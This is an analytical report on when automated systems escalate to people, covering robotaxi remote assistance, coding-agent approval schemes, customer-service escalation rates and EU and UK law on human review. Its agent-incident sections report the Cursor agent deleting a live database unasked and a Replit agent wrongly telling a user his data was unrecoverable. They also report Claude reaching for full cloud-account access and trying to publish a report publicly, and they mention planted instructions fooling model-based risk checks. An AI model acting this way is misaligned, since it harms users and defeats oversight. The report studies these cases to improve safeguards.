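The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers over about 50 million miles. Its researchers read federal crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% depends on the researchers' judgment, since they counted only 22% of 736 incidents involving automated vehicles. But the rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people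 (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). Even if the true number of Waymo crashes were double the researchers' count, its rate would still be 37% lower. The reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

Critics mainly object to what the comparisons leave out. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. An earlier version of Waymo's data page used human benchmarks for surface streets, so its results were of little use for judging freeway driving. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, easier to beat than a sober professional, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

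### Why few crashes don't mean good answers

The crash record is good evidence that Waymo's whole system, including its remote staff, is safer than average drivers on the roads it uses. It is poor evidence about the help requests, because it leaves out mistakes that don't cause crashes. The car that passed the school bus added crash-free miles to the record, and a car that blocks an ambulance while it waits for an answer may not crash either.

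Wrong answers could also be common without affecting the crash rate much. Suppose that Waymo's cars ask for help once every 100 miles, that staff answer 1% of requests wrongly, and that one wrong answer in 10,000 leads to an injury crash. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week, so there would be 40,000 requests and 400 wrong answers a week, and one extra injury crash every 25 weeks. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports 0.58 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix. At that rate, the fleet would have about 58 injury crashes in the same 25 weeks. If staff made twice as many mistakes, they would add only one more crash, which would be too few to notice in the crash rate.

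Waymo logs every exchange, so it could measure the accuracy of the answers directly by auditing a random sample, as suggested for insurance denials. To find missed escalations, the auditors would also need recordings of situations in which the car didn't ask for help.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that a car waits for the answer when it asks for this confirmation. The table combines that filing with the city's records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal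 Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests far exceed their usual number, and answers slow down |
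| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars must have stopped more than once, but some news reports and a city agency described the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED for *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city's records show at least four.

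The phone line for emergency services was also overwhelmed. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could generally handle them. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Waymo's explanation largely supports him, because the company had kept a precaution designed for a small fleet after the fleet grew. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). That may have made matters worse, though in its filing Waymo blames the number of requests.

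Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. At a city hearing in March 2026, it said it had improved its staffing for major incidents. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo had also begun to triage problems. Waymo wouldn't say how many staff it had added or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders can't judge whether the changes are enough.

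### How many people it takes

The average number of staff busy at any moment is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each answer takes. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask once an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds:

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{30}{3{,}600} \approx 8.3.$$

At twenty times that rate, about 167 people would be busy. Waymo doesn't publish its real rates, but it had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco at the time of the outage.

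Nine people on duty would be too few to do the work of 8.3, because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive independently, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 34 seconds with nine staff and about 1.4 seconds with twelve, so a few spare people are enough on an ordinary day.

During a blackout, many cars ask for help at once. If all 70 of Waymo's remote staff worldwide answered only these 1,000 cars, they could give 8,400 answers an hour, but the cars would need 20,000. Each car would get an answer about every seven minutes instead of every three, and would spend about four of those seven minutes waiting. At any moment, about 580 of the 1,000 cars would be waiting for an answer. Stuck cars can also block one another, as a comment from Stanford CIS points out, so staff may have to free them in a particular order.

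Staff can work more efficiently by answering a question once for all the cars that share it. If the 1,000 cars were spread over 200 dark junctions, 70 people could confirm in about a minute and a half that the signals were out at every junction. Each car would still have to determine on its own when it was safe to cross. With Waymo's blackout marking, one decision can cover a whole district.

### What the car should do if nobody answers

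As the queue grows, cars wait longer for answers, so the confidence threshold below which they ask should fall. Suppose a wrong move at a junction where the traffic lights are out carries a penalty of 1,000, asking normally carries a penalty of 1, and staff are right 99.5% of the time. The threshold is then 99.4%, and a car that is 97% sure should ask. If a four-minute wait in the junction raises the penalty for asking to 50, the threshold drops to 94.5%, and the same car should treat the junction as a four-way stop and go. Going has an expected penalty of 30, so the car should pull over instead if it can do so at a lower penalty.

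An escalation path for urgent cases therefore needs a time limit and a default action for when nobody answers. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck must remain safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars are designed to find a place to pull over if they lose their connection, but in the power cut some stayed where they were with a request still pending. Stopping was a bad default in front of an ambulance, although it was the right one beside the school bus.

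The operator also has to reduce demand for remote help before the queue grows too long. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will add staff or take robotaxis out of service if necessary. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend rides after requests surged, and cars already on the street kept causing problems for hours.

Emergency services need their own line, with staff who don't also handle the cars' requests. From July 2026, California law requires companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. Someone at the scene may still have to move the car. A police officer did so after a shooting in Austin in March 2026, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

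San Francisco wants regulators to require each company to have an emergency plan that scales with its fleet, and to test that plan in exercises with the city. If the blackout example involved 3,000 cars instead of 1,000, answering them promptly would take 500 people. No company is likely to keep that many people on standby for a power cut, so the exercises should include one in which nobody answers the cars.

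## Coding and customer-service agents in company use

A coding agent usually asks for help from the programmer who gave it the task, whereas a robotaxi asks a stranger in a remote office. Coding agents edit software, run commands and connect to outside services. They can take hundreds of steps in an afternoon, too many for the programmer to consider each one carefully, so the employer has to choose which steps need the programmer's approval. Companies that use customer-service agents must similarly choose which chats to hand to a person, but the employee who takes over probably knows nothing about the customer.

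### Permission prompts

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to ask a person before every action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default before running any command or changing any file. Each request, called a permission prompt, shows the user the proposed action, such as deleting a folder, and the agent waits for her to approve or refuse it.

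This needs no estimate of the agent's confidence, but it uses up the user's attention. If a session has 200 prompts and each takes ten seconds to read properly, the user spends about 33 minutes reading them. Anthropic says that people stop paying close attention over time, which it calls approval fatigue. In the threshold formula, the reviewer's accuracy, $h$, is fixed for a given case, but here it falls as the number of prompts grows. A prompt about a harmless command therefore takes up ten seconds and also makes the user less likely to catch a dangerous command later.

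### Rules by type of action

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for companies that build agents, aims to reserve people's attention for the decisions they can improve. As a baseline, an agent may read data without approval but needs one person's approval for low-risk changes. Payments, data deletion and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, such as a second reviewer or confirmation through a separate channel.

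Actions that grant access belong on the list too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, and an automated check stopped it.

| Type of action | Example | Why a person should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Deleting a customer database | Nobody can undo a mistake |
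| External | Putting an internal report on a public site | Outsiders may copy it before anyone takes it down |
| Financial | Issuing a large refund | The company may not get the money back |
| Privileged | Granting full control of a cloud account | One mistake makes bigger ones possible |

AWS recommends sorting actions into these types with ordinary code that follows fixed rules, rather than with a language model. Agents often read web pages and emails, where an attacker can plant instructions. Those instructions could cause a model that reads the same text to rate a dangerous action as low-risk. AWS would let a model suggest a type, provided that fixed rules recheck it.

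A user who is tired of approving the same test command can also approve it once for all future runs. AWS accepts this for routine work if the approval covers a specific command or resource and someone can revoke it later. Approving a whole class of commands is much riskier. For example, permission to run any Python program lets an agent do almost anything, including deleting files or sending them elsewhere.

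AWS's baseline suits an agent that changes a few business records better than one that writes software. Every file edit is a low-risk change, so approving each one would cause the fatigue AWS warns about. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a narrower rule that required approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt people about eight times in every 1,000 actions. The 0.8% figure is approximate because Claude classified the actions and couldn't always distinguish real work from tests.

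### How users supervise Claude Code

The same research found that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it run without any approvals and also interrupt it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users stop the agent in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

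Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Anthropic uses this evidence to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when customers let it do more, but its argument is consistent with AWS's warning about reviewers who approve everything.

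Interrupting is a weaker safeguard than escalation, because users have to notice the problem themselves and the action may already have taken effect. Interrupting is fairly easy during a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long.

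The agent also stops on its own, and it asks clarifying questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops are to get approval before an action. Users most often interrupt to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Some of these interruptions are probably missed escalations, where the agent lacked a fact and carried on without asking.

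It is a good sign that the agent asks more on harder tasks, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, this doesn't show that it asks at the right moments. The coding models tested earlier were poorly calibrated, and their confidence was little help in telling good code from bad. People also seem to supervise hard tasks less. Some human involvement was found in 87% of the actions that customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% of those on highly complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

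### Approval out of habit, and automated screening

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts but reject a large minority of the plans the agent presents before starting work. It takes this as a sign that many people click through prompts without reading them. The approval rate alone can't show this, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a reviewer who makes no mistakes still approves 99% of commands, compared with 100% for a reviewer who approves everything without reading.

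A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who refuses it. An outside firm did this for Anthropic with about a thousand paid testers, and most approved the command. They did worse as sessions went on. Anthropic's automated screening, called auto mode, blocked the great majority of the same commands.

Claude Code's auto mode checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

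The study probably exaggerates how careless programmers are. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and may have assumed that the commands they approved could do no damage. The comparison also covered only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often auto mode blocks harmless ones. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that some harmful commands still got through. He wants more independent confirmation, particularly of Anthropic's claims about resisting planted instructions.

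Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was more than twice as common with manual approval as with auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The comparison could also mislead if the safety systems flagged more auto-mode sessions for trivial reasons, since serious harm would then make up a smaller share of the flagged auto-mode sessions.

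### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Cape Argus' *AI Coding Agent Cursor Deletes PocketOS Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) quotes the founder, Jeremy Crane, who said that one request to the hosting company, Railway, deleted the database and the backups stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS first used a three-month-old backup and later recovered its data.

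Nobody had asked the agent to delete the database. When Crane questioned it, it replied that it had been trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials and that "I should have asked you first". A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but the hosting company, Railway, confirms what happened. Its account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the command that deleted the database.

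The agent had apparently already been given a rule about destructive actions. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, it quoted a rule against destructive git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. Git tracks versions of code, and the deletion was a request to a hosting service, so the rule as quoted didn't strictly cover it. A broader instruction might have helped, but the model could have ignored that too. A block built into Railway's system would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did.

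Railway already gave customers who deleted a database through its website 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by software took effect at once. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to software requests. The delay makes mistakes less harmful, which reduces the need for approval. Suppose a permanent deletion costs 10,000, a deletion that someone can undo costs 50, a review costs 5 and the reviewer is right 98% of the time. The accuracy above which an agent should act without review is then 97.95% without the delay and 88% with it.

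An agent's assessment of whether an action is reversible may be unreliable. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a coding company, deleted a user's database and told him he couldn't restore it. He then recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). This supports AWS's advice to sort actions by fixed rules.

The PocketOS deletion and one of Anthropic's internal incidents both began with an ordinary obstacle. In Anthropic's case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A company could require its agents to ask a person whenever a step fails and the workaround needs access or actions that the task didn't mention. Agents would then also ask about some harmless workarounds, but in both these cases a question would have taken very little time.

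### Salesforce's steady 32%

Companies often judge a customer-service agent by the share of chats it passes to staff. Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform for building such agents. In an index published on 7 August 2026, Salesforce (2026) reports that its customers' agents escalated 32% of their conversations, and that this rate held steady while the number of service chats they handled rose 170-fold.

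The sample consists of businesses that had agents in production every month from February 2025 to April 2026, but Salesforce doesn't state how many. A business that abandoned its agent after three months isn't in the data, so the results describe customers who were satisfied enough to continue.

Salesforce also doesn't define escalation. The 32% could include customers who demanded a person at once, chats that a company rule always sends to staff, and chats the agent handed over because it detected that it couldn't help. It may leave out customers who gave up and telephoned instead. Salesforce says agents "solved" seven out of ten chats without human help. That is close to the 68% that weren't escalated, so Salesforce may be counting every such chat as solved, including those where the customer got a wrong answer and left.

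Salesforce describes the 170-fold increase in two ways. Its news page applies the figure to the number of chats, while its page for the index itself applies it to the share of service sessions that agents handled. If the second version is right, agents must have handled less than 0.6% of sessions at the start, because a share can't exceed 100%.

The steady escalation rate does not prove, as the index page claims, that agents can scale without making the customer's experience worse, because the work changed over the period. The average agent could use two skills at the beginning of 2025 and six by the end. The rate could have stayed steady because better agents took on harder questions, or because worse agents took on easier ones. Willing (2026), in *Salesforce Says Agentforce Adoption Is Accelerating*, also warns that unclear measures of success could affect whether the activity improves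 customer service. Salesforce reports that service organisations name customer satisfaction as the measure that improved most. That is better evidence than the escalation rate, though it is self-reported.

The escalation rate can also stay the same while the agent changes which chats it escalates. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 chats are about refunds. At first the agent escalates 100 of those and 220 of the other 800. After an update it escalates 40 refund chats and 280 others. The rate is 32% both times, but the agent now handles 160 refund chats by itself instead of 100.

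### The people making calls for Meta's Muse

Muse is a personal agent that Meta released in September 2026. Users can tell it to phone American businesses, for example to book a haircut or ask whether a shop has something in stock. *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters story in The Business Times based on internal posts, reported that Meta had enrolled half its employees in a test in which contractors made some of the calls.

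A Meta vice-president wrote that, in some tests, human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%. She wrote that AI calling achieved a "lower percentage" but gave no figure. Part of the gap may come from businesses refusing to talk to an AI, rather than from how well it talks or decides. One employee said his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard the caller was an AI.

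Without the AI's success rate, nobody outside Meta can calculate when a human caller is worth paying for. Suppose people succeed on 96% of calls. If the AI succeeds on 90%, a human caller is worthwhile only when a failed call costs more than about 17 times the extra expense of using a person. If the AI succeeds on 60%, that threshold falls to about three times the extra expense. Meta would also need separate success rates for different kinds of call, because a person might be essential to call an insurer that hangs up on AI but unnecessary to call a hairdresser.

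Handing a call to a human contractor also reduces the user's privacy, because the contractor needs to know what the user wants. That could include a medical problem or an account number. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, reports that one tester learned only afterwards that a person had made the call, and worried about what they had shared. Meta told employees that the contractors had received a lot of data safety training. One employee replied that training isn't a security mechanism. Another employee found from a transcript that a contractor had made a racist reference while negotiating his bill.

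The vice-president conceded that starting the test without proper disclosures was "a miss" and said Meta had withdrawn the feature for now. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that the company would release it only with proper disclosures. A better escalation path would ask the user before handing a call to a contractor, and would share only the details needed for the call. A user might let a stranger book her haircut but prefer to phone her doctor herself.

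Koebler notes that it is unclear how often Muse passed calls to people. Google was more open about Duplex, an earlier system that phoned restaurants and other businesses. In *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, Shivam writes that in 2019 people started about a quarter of Duplex calls and had to step in on 15% of the calls the AI started. People therefore took part in about 36% of all calls, more than twice the 15% figure.

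### Two agents with the same escalation rate

Suppose two customer-service agents each handle 1,000 chats and would get 200 wrong without human help. Each escalates 320 chats, or 32%. The first is good at recognising its likely errors, so the chats it escalates include 160 of the 200 it would get wrong. The second picks chats at random, so it escalates 32% of the chats it would get wrong, or 64 of the 200.

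| Per 1,000 chats | Escalates likely errors | Escalates at random |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 320 | 320 |
| Unnecessary escalations | 160 | 256 |
| Missed escalations | 40 | 136 |
| Error rate in chats the agent keeps | 5.9% | 20% |

The second agent has more than three times as many missed escalations, yet the two have identical escalation rates. In general, let $e$ be the escalation rate, $w$ the share of chats the agent would get wrong and $s$ the share of those errors that it escalates. Then

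$$\text{missed} = w(1-s), \qquad \text{unnecessary} = e - ws.$$

The escalation rate measures only $e$. If $e$ is 32% and $w$ is 20%, missed escalations could be anywhere from none to 20% of all chats. An agent that escalates at random has $s = e$, so a company can test how well its agent chooses by checking that $s$ is clearly higher than $e$. For the first agent, $s$ is 80%.

Results for customers also depend on how accurate the staff are. Suppose staff correctly answer 80% of the chats that the agent would get wrong and 95% of the others. They would make 40 errors on the chats the first agent escalates and about 26 on those the second escalates. Adding the chats that each agent should have escalated but didn't brings the total to 80 wrong answers with the first agent and about 162 with the second.

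Staff are right on 87.5% of the chats they receive from the first agent and 92% of those from the second, because the second sends them so many easy ones. A manager who looked only at staff accuracy would therefore get the comparison between the agents backwards.

If a wrong answer costs 40 and a handover costs 5, errors and handovers cost 4,800 per 1,000 chats with the first agent and 8,064 with the second, which escalates at random. Without escalation, the total would be 8,000 for either agent. Random escalation therefore costs slightly more than no escalation in this example, even though staff are more accurate than the agent.

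### What a company has to measure

To find missed escalations, someone has to check chats that the agent kept. A random sample of 200 would contain about 12 errors for the first agent and 40 for the second, a difference easily large enough to tell them apart. As with Utah's prescription renewals, a random sample may well miss rare, serious mistakes, so the company should also check a larger share of the chats where the agent took a serious action, such as closing a customer's account.

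Unnecessary escalations are harder to count, because the agent never gives its answer. The company can have the agent record its intended answer before each handover, then have someone judge a sample of those answers. About half of the first agent's recorded answers would be wrong.

The company should check reviewers' accuracy in a similar way. Planted cases, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, show whether reviewers read what they approve. The company should also give staff some of the chats that the agent kept, without showing them its answers. In the example, staff would get about 94% of the first agent's kept chats right, the same as the agent, so escalating more of them at random would add cost without improving accuracy. Staff would get 92% of the second agent's kept chats right, compared with the agent's 80%, but escalating more at random would still cost slightly more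 than it saved. The company should therefore improve how the second agent chooses which chats to escalate before adding staff.

The company also has to track what happens after the handover. If 40 of the 320 customers leave while waiting for a person, the escalation rate is still 32%, but one in eight of them got no help. It is useful to record how long each customer waited, whether the problem was solved, whether the customer came back about it within a week, and whether anyone later reversed the decision. Repeat contact is an imperfect measure, because a customer wrongly refused a refund may shop elsewhere.

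Each record should include what triggered the handover. If 200 of the 320 customers had asked for a person, the agent would have chosen to escalate only 120 cases, and the company should calculate $s$ separately for those 120. It should also keep separate figures for each version of the agent and each type of request, so that a sudden drop in refund escalations is visible even when the overall rate stays at 32%.

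## What the law requires of human review

A company can largely decide which refund chats its agent passes to staff. If the agent refuses loans, data-protection law limits that choice, and the EU's AI Act will add more duties from December 2027. If a lender's agent would refuse 300 of the 1,000 applications it receives each month, the law where the lender operates determines whether a loan officer has to look at those 300, and when.

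### Article 22 and the credit score

The main EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. For example, a lender that relies on contract or consent must still let an applicant give her side, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

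The rule clearly covers a decision to refuse credit, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. It was less clear whether a credit score counts as a decision. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

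The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court wanted to close a gap that left the applicant without an explanation, since the bank had to give one but couldn't, and the agency that understood the score didn't have to.

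The Court did not define "strongly" with a number. It relied on the German court's description of banks, in which a poor score leads to refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*). The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, so a lender can break it even if no applicant objects. The case then returned to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law provides an exemption for credit scoring (Michalsons).

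So having an officer review the loan agent's recommendations doesn't necessarily take the lender outside Article 22. If she confirms 297 of the 300 refusals, a court could by the same reasoning treat the agent's recommendation as the decision. But, as with Claude Code's permission prompts, a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether she reads what she approves, so a court would need to know what she does with each file.

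### When a person's involvement counts

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes two legal roles for human review. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it can itself be a legal duty. If an officer makes the decision before the refusal letter goes out, the decision may fall outside Article 22. If an officer reconsiders a refusal because the applicant complained, the review is a safeguard for an automated decision. It isn't escalation, because the refusal has already taken effect.

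The difference matters because many applicants won't complain. Suppose 30 of the 300 refusals are wrong and one in ten of those applicants asks for a person to review the decision. Even an officer who makes no mistakes can then correct only three of the 30.

Under LOTI's standard, review must be more than a token gesture, and should be timely, meaningful and competent. The officer would therefore need to see the file before the refusal goes out, including the payslips and bank statements as well as the agent's conclusion. She would also need to know enough about lending to disagree, and be free to approve the loan without first persuading her manager. At ten minutes a file, reviewing 300 refusals a month takes 50 hours, or nearly a third of a full-time job. An officer who clears them all in an hour and 40 minutes spends an average of 20 seconds on each.

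### The UK's more permissive rule

The UK has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated assessment of personal characteristics such as finances. An officer who signs whatever the agent recommends is unlikely to count as meaningfully involved.

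The UK now also allows many more automated decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. A British lender can usually let its agent refuse applicants without relying on one of the EU's three exceptions. But *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Act requires the lender to tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

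Stricter limits remain for decisions that use "special category" data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Public Law Project objected in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that people would lose the right to avoid significant automated decisions that don't use such data. The distinction could be hard to apply to loans, because an income figure isn't special category data, but an agent that reads bank statements might infer an illness from payments to a clinic.

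If human review is only a token step, the lender's refusal is therefore unlawful in the EU unless an exception applies. In the UK, the refusal is usually a lawful automated decision, but the lender breaks the law if it withholds the safeguards because it believes a person decided.

British ministers can also make regulations that define which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. These could allow 20-second approvals or rule them out. The data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

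### What an overseer must be able to do under the AI Act

GDPR regulates the decision about an individual applicant, whereas the AI Act regulates the system that makes or supports it. Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, known as Annex III. Under Article 14, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording. The system must enable the people assigned to oversee it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

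- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

None of this requires an officer to approve each refusal. A lender might satisfy Article 14 with staff who watch for unusual patterns and can stop the agent, but break Article 22 of the GDPR because nobody was meaningfully involved in the individual refusals.

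Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it for as long as they are in use. The provider must state in the instructions what that level is and how it was measured. An overall average isn't enough to set an escalation threshold, so the lender would also need accuracy figures for different kinds of application and for its own staff.

The Act calls the lender a deployer and sets out its duties in Article 26. The lender must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In 2026, lawmakers relaxed the Act's general duty to train staff in AI, but the stricter duty for high-risk systems remains (Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI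 Enters Into Force Today* (2026)).

### Two people for a face match

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two may come from different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system.

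Both checkers must confirm a match, whereas Doctronic's reviewers in Utah reached 97% agreement under a rule that approval from either physician was enough. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both confirm only 1%. But if the second checker just copies the first checker's answer half the time, 5.5% of false matches get through, so the word "separately" matters a great deal. Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more true matches. If each checker independently rejects 5% of them, the pair rejects almost 10%.

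EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or detention, so the exception could remove the check where it matters most.

### When the high-risk rules apply

The duties in Articles 14, 15 and 26 were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. A few days before that deadline, Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

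| High-risk system | Example | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Assessing creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The new dates won't move automatically if the remaining standards are late.

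Systems in use before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A private lender that launched its agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk duties for years if it made no such change. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change.

### Singapore's advice on approval by habit

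Singapore has no standalone AI law, and IMDA's framework for agents is voluntary (Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026)). Existing laws still apply to agents, and the government told Parliament in October that it was reviewing how to strengthen its safeguards for them (The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). A lender also has to consider the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, which released guidelines on managing AI risk that month (The Business Times' *How human should an AI agent seem?*).

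IMDA's framework isn't binding, but it gives more practical advice than the European laws on when an agent should stop and ask. It recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and would let users add their own limits. A loan refusal is probably high-stakes, though IMDA's examples are from healthcare and law. In a case study close to lending, agents at Bank of Singapore read customers' tax and property documents and draft a memo on where their wealth came from, but staff check the memo and make any decision.

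Another case study shows how a company can turn this advice into an escalation path. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos audits a sample of the automated requests.

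To measure approval by habit, IMDA suggests tracking override rates and response times, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. That comparison would miss the problem if all the lender's officers approved by habit. IMDA also suggests short approval requests that make the risk clear, and a written justification for high-risk decisions.

IMDA advises blocking an agent's action by default when no reviewer is reachable. For the loan agent, the action to block is sending the decision, so the application should wait. If the lender took "deny by default" to mean refusing the loan, the agent would refuse every applicant whenever the approval system failed.

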